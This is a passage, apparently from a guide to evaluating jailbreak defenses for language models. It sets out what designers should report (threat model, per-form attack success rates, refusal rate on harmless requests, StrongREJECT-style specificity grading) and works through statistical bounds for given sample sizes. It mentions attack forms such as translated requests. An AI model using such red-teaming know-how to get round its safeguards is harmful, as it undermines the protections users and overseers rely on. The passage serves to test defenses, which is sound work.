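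The designer should publish the threat model first, then the success rate for each form with and without the defense. The main figure should be the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, followed by the number of tries, the upper bound and the refusal rate for harmless requests. Graders should also record how specific the answers are, as StrongREJECT does, so that readers can tell a useful answer from an empty one.

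With 300 requests and no successes, the bound for any one form is about 1%, or 1.6% for 95% confidence in all seven bounds at once. If none of the 100 repeated requests succeeds, the share that an attacker could break within 100 tries is probably below 3%. The human test gives a looser bound, about 7% if none of the 40 requests succeeds.

These sample sizes are large enough to catch most of the failures that naive attacks have exposed in chatbots, but too small to test a defense against rare, catastrophic misuse, where even one success in 1,000 may be unacceptable. Testers can run the parts in the order of the table and stop as soon as one contradicts the designer's claim, so finding that a defense fails against a translated request would cost less than $200.
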